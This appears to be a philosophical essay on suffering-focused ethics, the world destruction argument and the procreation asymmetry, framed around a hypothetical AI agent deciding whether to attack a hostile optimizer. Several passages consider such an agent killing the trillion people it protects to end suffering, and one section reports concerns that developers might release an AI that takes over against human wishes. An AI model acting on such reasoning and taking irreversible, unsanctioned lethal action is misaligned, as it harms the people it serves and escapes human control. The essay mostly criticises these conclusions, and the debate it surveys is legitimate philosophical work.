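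A better reply is that the threshold may be vague. Knutsson observes that some people are bald and others are not, though no single hair makes the difference. *Many-valued logic and sequence arguments in value theory* (Knutsson, 2021) develops this idea using a logic in which statements can be something other than simply true or false. Each claim that numbers can make up for a slightly milder pain might then be almost true, even though the claim about the whole sequence is false. An agent with this view would have a clear answer about captives in agony but not about captives in moderate pain.

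*Lexical views without abrupt breaks* (Vinding, 2020) argues that a lexical view can avoid sudden jumps. For example, suppose that one person in pain of intensity 100 has a badness of 100, and that adding more people with the same pain raises the total towards 200 but never past it. Suppose also that the limit at every intensity is twice the badness of one case. Pain of intensity 99 in enough people is then worse than pain of intensity 100 in one person, because the total can rise to almost 198. But pain of intensity 49 is never worse than that one person's pain, however many people feel it, because the total never reaches 98.

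In this model, each new victim matters less than the last. If the optimizer already has a trillion minds in agony, adding another trillion would make the outcome almost no worse. That is hard to accept in a view meant to take extreme suffering seriously, and it also violates separability.

Knutsson also suggests capping the total value of happiness. If that total could never exceed a million units, happiness could offset 500,000 units of suffering but never two million. This avoids any jump in the badness of pain. However, once there are enough happy people, adding more is worth almost nothing, which again violates separability.

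Vinding also accuses Ord of assuming that value adds up like ordinary numbers, which rules out lexical views from the start. Ord's wording invites this criticism, but the scalding example uses only comparisons between groups of people, along with transitivity and separability. If we also assume completeness, a lexical view must have a sharp break somewhere in the sequence. Mogensen's proof relies on the same three principles, so anyone persuaded by it should expect a sharp break too.

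Mogensen mentions a further difficulty about risk but sets it aside. If no amount of good can offset a life of torture, it may seem that no amount can justify even a tiny increase in the chance of such a life. An agent who accepted this would have to base almost every decision on tiny differences in the probability of extreme suffering.

### Trade-offs within a life and between lives

Ord argues against strong negative utilitarianism by imagining a utopia without any suffering that is about to lose nearly all its joy. Its people would be left with potatoes and background music, but because they would not suffer, a strong negative utilitarian has no reason to prevent the loss. Vinding answers that words like "lose" bias the reader towards the status quo, and proposes a choice between creating a blissful world and creating one whose inhabitants are perfectly untroubled. Choosing the untroubled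 world then seems less outrageous. But the people the aligned AI might kill already exist and have plans, so Ord's framing is more relevant to this decision.

The main objection, according to Ord, applies whenever k, the weight given to suffering, is above 1. Suppose that everyone wants to accept 5 units of suffering in return for 10 units of happiness, where the units measure effects on a person's own wellbeing. The trade would make everyone better off. But if k is 10, its value is 10 − 50 = −40 per person, and the agent ought to prevent it.

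Knutsson doubts that people often accept suffering in exchange for happiness. Going to the gym may not involve real suffering, and it prevents worse health later. A clearer example is someone who takes money to be made ill in a medical trial and spends it on champagne instead of a decent sparkling wine. Knutsson thinks it reasonable to call that imprudent. Knutsson and Vinding also reject the way Ord measures wellbeing. If suffering is worse for a person than equally intense happiness is good for them, a trade that looks beneficial may leave them worse off.

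This answers the charge of harming everyone, but it implies that a trade was bad for some people who gladly made it. Vinding notes that traditional utilitarians must sometimes contradict people's own judgments too, for instance when people refuse intense suffering even for a much larger amount of happiness.

The captives get the agony while other people get the happiness, so the captives are not making a trade. Popper thought that pleasure could not outweigh pain, especially not when they belonged to different people. One could accept his point about different people and still agree with Ord about trades within a life.

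Ord suspects that many people who feel drawn to negative utilitarianism really care about helping the worst off. As a test, Ord asks whether you would rather spare a very fortunate person some minor suffering or give some happiness to a person whose life is wretched. Those who choose to help the wretched person are not simply putting suffering first. Ord may well be right about what motivates these people, but the distinction makes little difference here, because the captives are both suffering and the worst off.

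### What people say when asked

In *Population ethical intuitions*, Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022) asked 474 Americans online about an imaginary world of 1,000 people. One group was told that some of the inhabitants constantly felt as if they were falling in love and the others felt as if they were being tortured. Asked what percentage would have to be happy for the world's existence to be better than its non-existence, this group gave an average answer of about 76 percent, or roughly three happy people for every unhappy one. The other group was asked what percentage of each person's time would have to be happy, and its average answer was 75 percent. Popper's distinction between suffering outweighed by the same person's happiness and suffering outweighed by someone else's apparently made no difference to the answers.

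With a k of 3, coexistence scores 70 in the earlier example and destruction scores 17. To favour destruction, a participant would have had to require that about 90 percent of people be happy.

But torture may be more intense than falling in love, in which case a three-to-one ratio is compatible with a k of 1. The researchers told another 278 people to assume mild happiness and mild suffering of equal intensity. The average answer fell to about 61 percent, or a k of about 1.5. The most common answer was 51 percent, and 37 percent of participants answered either 50 or 51. So a large minority weighed the two equally, and part of the original ratio probably reflected beliefs about intensity.

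Another study, with 356 participants, used a scale from −100 (the worst suffering imaginable) to +100 (the greatest bliss imaginable), with mild feelings at about −1 and +1. When happiness and suffering were both extreme, the average participant wanted 72 percent of people to be happy. The figure was 62 percent for extreme happiness and mild suffering, and 82 percent for mild happiness and extreme suffering. Taken literally, the 62 percent implies a k of about 160 and the 82 percent a k of about 0.05, and these values are inconsistent. Participants evidently paid much more attention to the number of people than to how intensely those people felt.

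People's answers also depend heavily on how the question is worded. In an earlier pilot by the psychologists Paul Rozin and Edward Royzman, which Caviola and colleagues describe, 14 people considered pressing a button that would give one person a minute of intense pain and ten others a minute of similarly intense pleasure. All refused, and 13 said that no number of beneficiaries would change their minds. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* reports another pilot, in which people wanted about 100 happy people for each unhappy one before they would press a button to create a new world. With a k of 100, destruction would be far better in the example, scoring −80 against −900 for coexistence. However, people may be reluctant to press any button that hurts someone, and the agent's button would kill people.

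Some intuitions also look like mistakes. Caviola and colleagues found that participants tended to prefer a world with 1,000 people at a welfare level of −100 and another 1,000 at −90 to a world with only the first group, apparently because the average was higher. By that standard, an optimizer could improve its domain by adding captives and torturing them slightly less than the others. Participants who had been told to reflect were less inclined to judge by averages.

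Reinstein, summarising two outside evaluations of the study for The Unjournal, calls it a strong start that needs more follow-up before anyone can be confident about what people in general believe. Even a perfect survey would not show whether those beliefs are right. Caviola and colleagues suggest that evolution may have made humans more sensitive to bad events than to good ones, because failing to avoid a danger could be fatal while missing a pleasure rarely was. If so, the worst human suffering may be more intense than the greatest human happiness, and an agent should take that into account when it protects humans. But the agent could not assume the same of digital minds, which need not have evolved.

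The surveys are evidence that the public does not hold strong negative utilitarianism, since most people accept that happiness can make up for some suffering when they judge a world as a whole. But the survey results are far too unstable to determine whether an agent's k should be above or below 8.9.

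## Does giving priority to suffering commit one to destroying everything?

If k is high enough, the agent has a reason to destroy the hostile optimizer. It may also have a reason to kill the trillion people it protects, because some of them will suffer and killing them all is the surest way to prevent that. Philosophers have raised this objection to negative utilitarianism, usually called the world destruction argument, for about seventy years.

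### The ruler's weapon

The Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius published this argument against his own view in 1955. He could not see how any amount of good could outweigh the worst evils, and he believed that the worst suffering made human life as a whole an evil. He also believed that the right act was the one with the best results. Together, these beliefs implied that one ought to blow up the world, which he found absurd. He kept the pessimism but came to doubt the rule about right action, as Knutsson recounts in an interview with Lars Bergström, who debated Hedenius in the 1970s.

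Bergström argued that a pessimist should work to make the future good instead of ending it. Hedenius wondered who could do that. In the interview, Bergström concedes that no single person could, so Hedenius, by his own principles, ought to have worked towards extinction. An aligned AI that protects several star systems can do far more than one philosopher, so Bergström's argument is stronger when applied to the AI than it was when applied to Hedenius.

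R. N. Smart gave the English version of this objection in *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958), a two-page reply to Popper. Smart imagines a ruler with a weapon that could destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. Everyone alive would otherwise suffer at least a little before dying naturally, so using the weapon would reduce suffering, and negative utilitarianism would make it the ruler's duty. Yet "we should assuredly regard such an action as wicked", Smart writes. Smart adds that the same reasoning would favour murdering individuals, because the toothache and illness that most people can expect are worse than a brief stab in the back.

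Popper also held two other principles, which Smart summarises as "Tolerate the tolerant" and "No tyranny". Smart thought these could be justified by the misery that tyranny causes in the long run, but that justification doesn't count against using the weapon, since nobody would be left to suffer under tyranny. Smart's brother, the utilitarian philosopher J. J. C. Smart, later wrote in another paper called *Negative utilitarianism* that a charitable reader should not take Popper to be a negative utilitarian in this sense. On that reading Popper escapes the objection, but it still applies to anyone who does hold the view.

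The argument can be set out in six steps:

1. The right act is the one that leaves the least suffering.
2. If sentient life continues, there will be some suffering.
3. Someone can kill every sentient being painlessly, and this would leave less suffering than anything else that person could do.
4. So that person ought to kill everyone.
5. But killing everyone would be wrong.
6. So step 1 is false.

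Some defenders of negative utilitarianism reject step 3. David Pearce argues that nobody could plan the end of all life without causing great distress, and Clark Wolf argues that a policy of killing the miserable would terrify everyone else. Both are probably right about human plots, but the ruler's weapon works without warning, and a powerful AI might be able to strike before anyone noticed.

H. B. Acton and John Watkins objected that reducing suffering is different from eliminating it. J. J. C. Smart answered that this was like denying that zero is a number. Smart seems right, because an agent that minimises suffering has no reason to stop at one unit if it can reach zero.

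Tabatabaei (2026) reviews these replies in *From The Decrease of Suffering to The Destruction of The World* and thinks they miss a psychological danger. People who begin by removing sources of suffering may gradually move towards removing the sufferer. Tabatabaei's examples range from people who cut off painful relationships to the mass deaths at Jonestown and in the Heaven's Gate movement. These examples are weak evidence about negative utilitarianism, because neither group set out to minimise the world's suffering, and most people who leave a bad relationship never move towards removing the sufferer. Tabatabaei's proposal to add a right to life to the theory is more persuasive than the examples.

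### Killing everyone to make room for happier beings

Many of the critics who use the world destruction argument are sympathetic to traditional utilitarianism. Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, replies that their own theory has similar implications, and compares five cases:

| Case | What someone can do | Theory that implies it would be right |
|---|---|---|
| Elimination | Painlessly kill all humans, or all sentient beings on Earth | Negative utilitarianism |
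| Paradise with Suffering | Painlessly kill everyone in a paradise that would contain some suffering, perhaps mild and brief | Negative utilitarianism |
| Traditional Utilitarian Elimination | Painlessly kill everyone when the future would contain more suffering than happiness | Traditional utilitarianism |
| Suboptimal Earth | Kill everyone and replace them with beings who have slightly more wellbeing in total | Traditional utilitarianism |
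| Suboptimal Paradise | Do the same in a paradise with no suffering | Traditional utilitarianism |

The last two cases are versions of the replacement argument, which the philosopher Dale Jamieson described in 1984. If only total wellbeing matters, it is hard to say what is wrong with painlessly killing everyone and creating equally happy people in their place. According to Knutsson, philosophers have barely mentioned this argument in the academic literature since then, but they have kept citing the one against negative utilitarianism.

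Traditional Utilitarian Elimination may also be less far-fetched than it sounds. Knutsson cites two experts who scored the lives of American farm animals from −10 to 10. The animal welfare specialist Sara Shields gave −8 to chickens raised for meat and −7 to both caged hens and fish. The economist F. Bailey Norwood gave −8 to caged hens but 3 to chickens raised for meat. These scores are only judgement calls, but a traditional utilitarian who accepted Shields's scores and expected such farming to continue would have to ask whether the world's total wellbeing was positive.

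A small calculation shows how general the problem is. Suppose a paradise contains 100 units of good and 1 unit of suffering. Someone could leave its people alone, kill them all painlessly, or kill them to make room for twice as many new people with lives of the same quality.

| Option | Good | Suffering | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them alone | 100 | 1 | 100 − k |
| Kill everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
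| Kill and replace everyone | 200 | 2 | 200 − 2k |

Replacing everyone has the highest value if k is below 100, and killing everyone without replacing them does if k is above 100. Leaving them alone is never the single best option, and ties with the others only when k is exactly 100. No choice of k protects these people, so something besides the sum of good and suffering has to count, such as a right not to be killed or a special concern for people who already exist.

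### Are the two theories equally vulnerable?

Knutsson also asks whether the usual defences of utilitarianism work better for the traditional kind. One defence is that killing everyone would rarely be the best option in practice. Both kinds of utilitarian have reasons to compromise with people who disagree with them, and both could argue that choosing to kill would be evidence about how similar agents elsewhere behave. Knutsson thinks that neither nuclear war nor engineered disease is likely to kill everybody. Advanced AI might, but it could then spread through space and create far more beings who suffer, which gives a negative utilitarian a strong reason not to use it. A traditional utilitarian also has reason to be careful, since a mistake could prevent a vast happy future.

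Utilitarians can also say that a good person would become firmly disposed never to kill on this scale. But under their theory, the killing would still be right if it had the best results. And as Knutsson notes, the people most likely to face the choice, such as presidents and dictators, are those for whom it might be best to have a disposition that allows exceptions.

Knutsson thinks negative utilitarianism does better on how objectionable the killing would be. Killing to prevent something worse is among the least objectionable kinds of killing, as when a vet puts down a suffering animal or a police officer shoots someone who is about to commit murder. Killing to bring about more happiness has no such precedent. The two kinds of killing do differ in this way, but the examples don't support killing everyone, because the animal is suffering and the person shot is an aggressor, while most of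 the ruler's victims are neither.

Knutsson has a more radical reason for thinking that little would be lost, namely that no experience is ever better than neutral. Even major accomplishments have mainly brought Knutsson relief. Knutsson grants that people who report positive experiences may just be labeling the same experiences differently. This view could hardly justify killing a trillion people when most of them would say that they enjoy their lives.

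Carl Shulman, who is sympathetic to judging acts by their results but is not a utilitarian, would reject the replacement cases for a different reason. He argues that someone with billions of galaxies to fill could leave one for the people who already exist, and that refusing to do so would require absurd confidence in a single theory. Vinding observes that a pure traditional utilitarian cannot give this answer, because on that view it would still be better to fill that last galaxy with happier beings.

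Shulman also argues that utilitarians gain more from trade than from conflict, and should therefore commit in advance not to do such things. Shulman thinks even a ruler strong enough to ignore everyone else has reason to make this commitment, because the ruler might be living in a simulation or might one day meet aliens. Knutsson objects that these reasons are speculative and that new discoveries could weaken them.

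Shulman argues more convincingly that negative utilitarianism conflicts more sharply with what other people want than traditional utilitarianism does, because it places no value on a life even when the person living it does. A traditional utilitarian has a reason to keep happy people alive until something better can replace them, but a strong negative utilitarian does not. In a paradise without suffering, the theory would permit painless killing, because the amount of suffering would stay at zero.

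The two theories are therefore not equally dangerous to happy people, although both can require killing them. Still, Knutsson shows that a traditional utilitarian cannot reject negative utilitarianism merely because it could require killing everyone. The comparison is no reason to accept either theory, and someone who finds all five cases appalling can reject both.

### The replacement argument at AI companies

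The beings who replace humanity in these cases could be machines. Torbjörn Tännsjö, a traditional utilitarian, has imagined a night sky where every light is "a blissful robot", and hopes that such beings will one day take our place. Knutsson notes that Tännsjö may have had a peaceful, gradual change in mind.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues in *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, 2026) that this kind of thinking has become a danger to humanity. He says many people who develop AI are total utilitarians, who want the greatest possible sum of wellbeing. If AI systems could get much more pleasure than humans from the same resources, giving everything to the AI systems would maximise that sum.

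The essay offers three kinds of evidence. Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley, estimates that about 10 percent of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI will be morally superior, and about 5 percent because they think it will be fitter to survive. Senior staff at Anthropic and other companies have ties to effective altruism, which Hendrycks describes as aligned with utilitarianism. Hendrycks also quotes philosophers and researchers who welcome AI control or compare it favourably with the alternatives. One paper, by Shulman and Nick Bostrom, discusses a compromise in which digital minds receive 99.99 percent of resources and humans the rest.

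This evidence is suggestive but weak. Critch's figures are one researcher's estimates, and we can't infer from people's professional or personal ties what they would do with the power to replace humanity. Hendrycks compares the human share in the compromise to a terrarium, but that share, 0.01 percent of a billion galaxies, is 100,000 galaxies. Shulman has explicitly rejected sacrificing all existing people for a small proportional gain.

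Hendrycks concedes that perhaps none of the people named would endorse extinction, but argues that they could still be dangerous. Suppose the public votes to keep humans in control of AI. A utilitarian who thinks this will prevent an enormous amount of happiness might release an AI that takes over, and accept some risk that humans die out. This part of the argument is stronger, because a total utilitarian would accept such a risk if the possible gain were large enough. If one plan guarantees human survival and a future worth 1 unit, and another has a 50% chance of a future worth 100 and a 50% chance of extinction with nothing of value afterward, a total utilitarian prefers the second.

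Commenters in *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*, a forum discussion of the essay, reply that utilitarians can have good reasons to want humans to survive and stay in control. AI systems may be incapable of wellbeing, or may mostly suffer, and a misaligned one would pursue its own goals instead of anyone's happiness. One commenter adds that an unwelcome conclusion doesn't refute impartiality, since slave owners would also have found its conclusions unwelcome. These replies show that a careful utilitarian would oppose recklessly handing control to AI today. They would not apply if the new minds were known to be happy, as in Suboptimal Earth.

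Connor Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues that effective altruism has become too close to AI companies and too willing to let AI take over the future. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, argues that many others in Silicon Valley also want posthumans to take over, but want to become those posthumans themselves. If people freely chose this transformation and survived it, nobody would have killed them, so the replacement argument would apply only to those who were replaced.

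Hendrycks's preferred alternative also faces an objection about killing. *Eigenism* (Hendrycks, 2026) proposes that an agent multiply each being's wellbeing by how closely that being is connected to the agent's own pattern of information, then add up the results. *Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible* objects that the theory divides concern among copies. Killing ten billion happy people could then be neutral if copies of them existed elsewhere, and torturing a million copies of one person would be hardly worse than torturing one. An agent that followed this theory might see little reason to stop an optimizer that ran the same tortured mind a million times.

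### Adding a need for autonomy

Häyry (2023), in *Exit Duty Generator*, tries to keep negative utilitarianism's focus on what is bad while avoiding the duty to destroy. Like negative utilitarianism, Häyry's theory gives no weight to happiness. It recognises two basic needs, not to suffer and to direct one's own life, and holds that frustrating one is as bad as frustrating the other.

Under Häyry's theory, if a condition frustrates someone's basic needs and they can't remove it without help, other people have a provisional duty to remove it, unless the person is autonomous and accepts the condition. If removing it would frustrate the basic needs of others, Häyry leaves the verdict to a wider ethical inquiry that considers logic, common sense and proportionality.

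Häyry applies this to a "Big Red Button" that would make humanity vanish. The condition here is continued existence, which brings suffering. As long as humanity accepts that suffering, nobody has a duty to press the button. A unanimous, voluntary decision to die out would be rational but not obligatory. Animals cannot make such decisions, but they try to stay alive. Häyry thinks this may also be a form of autonomy and is reluctant to endorse their forced extinction.

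Häyry's theory avoids R. N. Smart's conclusion by adding a second value and restricting how anyone may pursue either, and Häyry admits that the restriction takes the theory beyond ordinary utilitarianism. The result also depends on treating humanity as a single party that has accepted its situation, but people in torment may not have accepted theirs. If they count separately, their need to stop suffering conflicts with everyone else's need for autonomy, and the theory does not determine what to do.

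Häyry's theory has the same gap when applied to the hostile optimizer. The optimizer's captives are suffering, do not accept it and cannot escape, so the agent has a provisional duty to help them. But an attack that killed any of the trillion people would frustrate their needs, so Häyry would defer the case. Even an attack on the optimizer alone might require deferral if the optimizer is autonomous. Häyry does allow that some claims are weak from the start, such as a meat-eater's claim against a farm animal. An optimizer's claim to go on torturing is surely weaker still, but the trillion people's claim to go on living is not weak. Häyry's revision removes the automatic duty to destroy everything, but it leaves the hardest version of the agent's choice to an inquiry that the theory does not describe.

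### A torturer and a pinprick

The objection has much less force against destroying a torturing system than against destroying a paradise. Suppose first that the agent can destroy the optimizer without harming any captives. R. N. Smart's ruler kills people who want to live in order to spare them ordinary pains, whereas the agent would be killing a torturer to stop the torture, which is close to Knutsson's example of the police officer. Few people horrified by the ruler would object to what the agent does.

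Suppose that a trillion people live in a paradise whose only remaining suffering is one pinprick, and that the agent can prevent it only by killing them all. If each life contains a million units of good and the pinprick is one unit of suffering, destruction is better only when k exceeds 10¹⁸, compared with about 8.9 in the earlier example of the two civilisations. On a lexical threshold view, the pinprick also doesn't justify destroying the paradise, because it is far below any sensible threshold.

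One can therefore give suffering great priority, and favour destroying the torturer, without having to favour destroying the paradise. Only strong negative utilitarianism and the strict view that a pinprick outweighs any amount of happiness would favour destroying both.

But a lexical threshold view gives less protection to a realistic civilisation. If just one person in a billion were in agony at any time, a population of a trillion would contain a thousand such people. On this view, no amount of good for the others could offset their suffering, so an empty world would be better. The agent would presumably look for treatments first, but these might always miss someone, whereas killing everyone would end all the agony. An agent that ranked outcomes this way and always chose the best one might destroy the optimizer and then kill its own people. Someone who accepts a lexical threshold therefore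 especially needs a separate rule against killing.

An attack that ends the torture but kills a tenth of the trillion falls between the two cases. It would stop serious suffering, so the comparison with toothache no longer applies. But it would also kill a hundred billion people who want to live, and the objection to killing them is as strong as it was in the paradise case. This leaves open whether they have rights that forbid killing them however much suffering is at stake.

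### What would come after?

Killing everyone reduces suffering in the long run only if nothing worse takes their place. Watkins suggested that sentient life might evolve again on a dead Earth, so anyone determined to abolish suffering would have to abolish the possibility of life as well. Tabatabaei reports that critics reply that even a few million years without suffering would be an improvement by the negative utilitarian's standard. This reply works if the new life would be no worse than the life that would otherwise have continued, and if the old inhabitants would not have prevented worse suffering elsewhere.

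People who give priority to suffering disagree about both conditions. Knutsson collects arguments on each side, many of them from Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering. If humans died out but other animals survived, wild animals, many of which starve or are eaten young, would have more room, and nobody would be left to help them. Human descendants might also relieve suffering on other planets, or settle regions that crueller aliens would otherwise take. But they might instead multiply suffering by spreading wildlife or sentient software through space. Even a one-in-a-million chance that they would fill more than a million planets with wildlife as miserable as Earth's would add more expected suffering than ending all wild-animal suffering on Earth would remove.

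The question about aliens also has a break-even point. Let p be the probability that others would settle a region if its present inhabitants died, and suppose they would cause x times as much suffering there as the inhabitants would. The inhabitants' survival then leads to less expected suffering only if p times x exceeds 1. If p is a quarter, the newcomers would have to cause more than four times as much suffering. They would probably also arrive later, perhaps by millions or billions of years, and so have less time and space in which to cause it. Nobody knows p or x, and humans are the only technological species anyone has observed.

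Even a strong negative utilitarian agent has a reason to preserve itself. If the war destroys both AIs, another hostile optimizer could claim their stars and planets. If the agent survives, it can keep watch over both regions. Unfortunately, this reason doesn't apply to the trillion people, because a machine that cannot suffer could guard the empty space without them.

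## What does the procreation asymmetry imply for lives not yet created?

If a machine guarded an empty region of space, nobody would suffer there, but nobody would be born there either. Whether that absence is a loss depends on whether we have any moral reason to create people because they would be happy. Many people think we have none, though they also think we have a strong reason not to create people who would be miserable. Philosophers call this pair of beliefs the procreation asymmetry:

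- If someone's life would be miserable, that alone is a strong moral reason not to create them.
- If someone's life would be happy, that alone is no moral reason to create them.

A "happy" life here is one worth living on the whole, so it can include some suffering. How much depends on the weight one gives to suffering within a life.

Frick (2014), in *'Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People'*, traces the asymmetry to a 1967 article by the philosopher Jan Narveson, and its name to a 1981 article by Jeff McMahan. Narveson later said that we favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people. Frick also distinguishes the claim about reasons above from the claim about value that a new miserable life makes the world worse but a new happy life doesn't make it better. An agent that chooses by ranking outcomes needs the claim about value.

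We seem to assume something similar in everyday decisions. Frick quotes the economist and philosopher John Broome, who points out that we judge road safety by the people it saves and ignore the descendants those people will have, although the descendants' total wellbeing is usually far greater. Broome argued against the asymmetry for almost fifteen years but admits he still feels drawn to it.

Not everyone shares the intuition behind the asymmetry. In an experiment by Dean Spears, nearly three-quarters of participants said there are reasons to create people just because they would be happy. *The Procreation Asymmetry Destabilized* (Aaron, 2022) rejects this result as invalid, citing confounding factors in the study, but still argues against the asymmetry on other grounds.

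### Three groups of beings

Attacking the hostile optimizer could stop it from creating miserable minds. An attack could also prevent happy lives, such as those of the trillion people's descendants. And it could kill or injure beings who already exist, including the trillion people themselves and the captives now in agony.

The asymmetry gives the agent a reason to prevent the miserable minds, though the optimizer would be creating them and the agent would only be allowing it. Pummer (2024), in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, extends the asymmetry to allowing lives to begin, but notes that the reason against allowing a miserable life may be weaker than the reason against creating one. The asymmetry also implies that the agent has no reason to bring the descendants into existence for their own sake.

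The procreation asymmetry implies nothing about killing existing beings. A person who dies painlessly at thirty still loses their life, while a person who is never born has no life to lose. Pummer accordingly recognises a strong reason to save each existing person and no such reason to create any particular happy person. Thornley points out in *The Procreation Asymmetry, Improvable-Life Avoidance, and Impairable-Life Acceptance* that the asymmetry does not cover cases where creating someone would also benefit or harm existing people, so it does not settle how to weigh new lives against harm to people already alive.

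Extending the asymmetry to killing requires a further premise. Christopher Belshaw holds that death is bad only for those who want to go on living, and that future pleasures cannot make up for pains in a being that lacks this desire. He concludes that there is a moral reason to kill animals and infants, though other people's interests usually override it. An agent that accepted this might erase every simple mind in its own territory, however pleasant their lives. McMahan (2024), in *Thou Shalt Not Create; But If Thou Dost, Thou Shalt Kill?*, replies that a greater pleasure an hour later can compensate an infant for a pain now, even if the infant did not want that pleasure in advance. This seems right, and it removes Belshaw's reason to kill.

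The optimizer may create more minds while the agent deliberates. The agent can still prevent the optimizer from creating a mind it plans to create next year. Once that mind exists, the agent can only free it, relieve its suffering, kill it or leave it where it is. This is a reason not to delay for long, provided the agent already has good evidence about what the optimizer will do.

### A small example

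Suppose destroying the optimizer would prevent 1,000 lives at a welfare level of −100 and 10,000 lives at +50, and would also reduce the welfare of 100 existing beings by 30 units each. This example weights units of happiness and suffering equally for simplicity, and leaves aside whether the agent has any right to impose the loss.

The attack would avert 100,000 units of misery. It would also prevent 500,000 units of happiness and take 3,000 units from existing beings. If every life counts equally, the loss of 503,000 exceeds the misery averted, and the agent should choose coexistence. But if uncreated happy lives count for nothing, the loss is 3,000, and destruction is better by 97,000. Raising the number of uncreated happy lives from 10,000 to ten billion would not change this second result.

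Under the asymmetry, only losses to existing beings can count against the attack. If it killed 2,000 people who each had 50 units of good life ahead of them, those losses would exactly equal the benefit of the attack. In the larger case, an attack that killed a hundred billion such people would have to prevent more than 50 billion lives at −100 units each to be justified. The asymmetry therefore makes destruction much easier to justify, but some attacks would still be wrong.

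### Can the two halves be reconciled?

The example shows how much depends on treating happiness and misery differently, but it is hard to say why we should. *A Portable Defense of the Procreation Asymmetry* (Earl, 2017) presents the problem as a dilemma. If only actual people matter morally, meaning those who have existed, do exist or will exist, then the happiness of someone we might create gives us no reason to create them, because they are merely possible when we decide. But a miserable person is merely possible too, and we surely have a reason not to create someone who would live in agony. If merely possible people do matter, we can explain that reason, but then we also seem to have a reason to create the happy person.

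One explanation of the asymmetry is that a miserable person can complain about having been created, while a happy person who is never created can't complain about anything. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?*, defends a related principle, that a person's loss counts against an outcome only if the person exists in that outcome. A tortured mind's loss counts because the mind exists in the world where it is tortured, but the happiness an uncreated person misses doesn't count because that person doesn't exist in the world where they miss it. Earl objects that this is ad hoc, because the main support for treating losses this way is the asymmetry itself.

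Frick (2020), in *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry*, attempts a deeper explanation. On this account, our reasons to make people happy are conditional on their existence, much as our reasons to keep promises are conditional on our having made them. You should keep a promise you have made, but you have no reason to make promises just so that you can keep them. If you know you would break a promise, however, you have a reason not to make it.

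Aaron sets out the logic by supposing that we have a reason to make this statement true: "If I create a person, that person's life is worth living." Creating a happy person makes it true. Creating nobody also makes it true, because a conditional is true whenever its "if" part is false. Only creating a miserable person makes it false. So we have a reason to avoid creating a miserable person, but no reason to prefer creating a happy person to creating nobody.

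Bykvist and Campbell (2025), in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, argue that this explanation relies on a further asymmetry that is itself unexplained. We have a reason not to create a miserable person, even though that person never exists if we act on it. So at least one kind of reason that concerns a particular person does not depend on that person's existence, and the explanation does not show why the reason to create a happy person can't be of the same kind. Making the conditional true gives us no reason to create happy people, but that does not rule out a reason from another source.

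The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell makes a similar point in reply to Frick's argument that if a potential person never exists, there is nobody for whose sake we should regret the missing happiness. The same reasoning implies that we have nobody for whose sake to welcome the absence of a miserable person's suffering. We do have reason to welcome it, so the argument has a false implication. Chappell also objects to the comparison with promises. Keeping a promise only avoids the bad of breaking it, so if lives resembled promises, the best one could say about a new life would be that nothing had gone wrong.

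These objections are convincing as criticisms of the explanation, but they don't show that the intuition is false. In at least one familiar case, promising, the prospect of failure is a reason not to start, while the prospect of success is no reason to start. But the comparison fits a prospective parent better than it fits the agent, which is deciding whether to use force to stop somebody else from making a promise they would break.

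Other defenders try to build a complete theory from the idea of complaints. In *Improving Lives and Avoiding Harm*, Campbell and Kaczmarek (2026) prove that any theory of this type has at least one of four unwelcome results. It may, in especially troubling cases, forbid creating good lives merely because those lives could have been better. It may also permit creating only miserable people when one could have created only happy ones, permit unlimited harm, or leave someone with no permissible option.

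One of their cases involves three options:

| Option | Ella | Fred |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −9 | does not exist |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | −10 | 1,000 |

Option 2 is plainly better than option 1, since everyone in it has a life worth living. But a theory by Michael McDermott permits option 1, because it lets Ella reasonably object only if an option that is better for her involves less total harm. Only option 2 is better for her, and the theory counts it as harming Fred by 999 units because he could have had 1,000. Option 1 harms Ella by only 10 units, so her objection fails.

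The third option causes the problem, even though nobody should choose it. This matters for the agent because it can usually choose among several versions of attack, coexistence, settlement and containment. *The parent trap* (Campbell and Kaczmarek, 2025) raises a similar difficulty for theories on which the rightness of an act depends on whether someone performs it. Under these theories, the mere availability of wrongful options can create a duty to have happy children, even if this leaves the parent worse off. A theory that gives sensible answers when the agent has only two options may therefore give absurd ones when it has more.

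### Happiness that permits but does not require

In the views discussed so far, uncreated happiness counts either fully or not at all. Pummer proposes that it counts in a different way. Some moral reasons can make an act obligatory, while others can only make it permissible. Suppose you could save a stranger from a falling boulder only by losing your legs. You have a strong reason to save the stranger, but the loss of your legs makes it permissible not to, without making it wrong to save them.

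Pummer applies this distinction to new lives. The suffering a life would contain can require us not to create it. The happiness it would contain can make creating it permissible, but can never require us to create it. For example, we may create Amy, who would have sixty happy years and six months of suffering. If happiness couldn't make creating a life permissible, nearly every birth would be wrong, since nearly every life contains some suffering.

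Pummer thinks one person's happiness can also justify creating another person's suffering. He thinks it is permissible to press a button that would create billions of very happy people on a distant planet and, unavoidably, one person whose life is slightly worse than nothing. He suspects it would still be permissible if that one person, Zeke, had sixty years of suffering and no happiness, though he calls this more controversial.

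Happiness justifies suffering more easily when the same person experiences both. No number of barely happy people could justify creating Zeke, because on this view small benefits to many people do not add up to outweigh a terrible harm to one.

In the earlier example, the 1,000 miserable lives give the agent a strong reason to attack, and the 10,000 happy lives might make it permissible not to. If they do, and if no right forbids the attack, the agent may either attack or coexist. Pummer doesn't say how many happy lives would offset a miserable one, and ten to one is far below billions to one. So although the happy lives count for something, it is unclear whether there are enough of them to make coexistence permissible.

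The permission also depends on what else the agent could do. On Pummer's view, happiness helps to justify an option only if that option would produce more happiness than the alternative. Creating Amy would be wrong if one could instead create Bobby, who would have sixty happy years and no suffering. Similarly, coexistence would be wrong if the agent could obtain a settlement that prevented the 1,000 miserable lives and preserved the 10,000 happy ones, with no other drawback. The happy lives would exist either way, so they would not help to justify coexistence.

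A war might also change which people are born rather than prevent births. It would change who meets whom and when they have children, so after a few generations completely different people might exist, perhaps with worse lives. Those people could not say that the war had made them worse off, since without it they would never have been born. This is an example of the non-identity problem.

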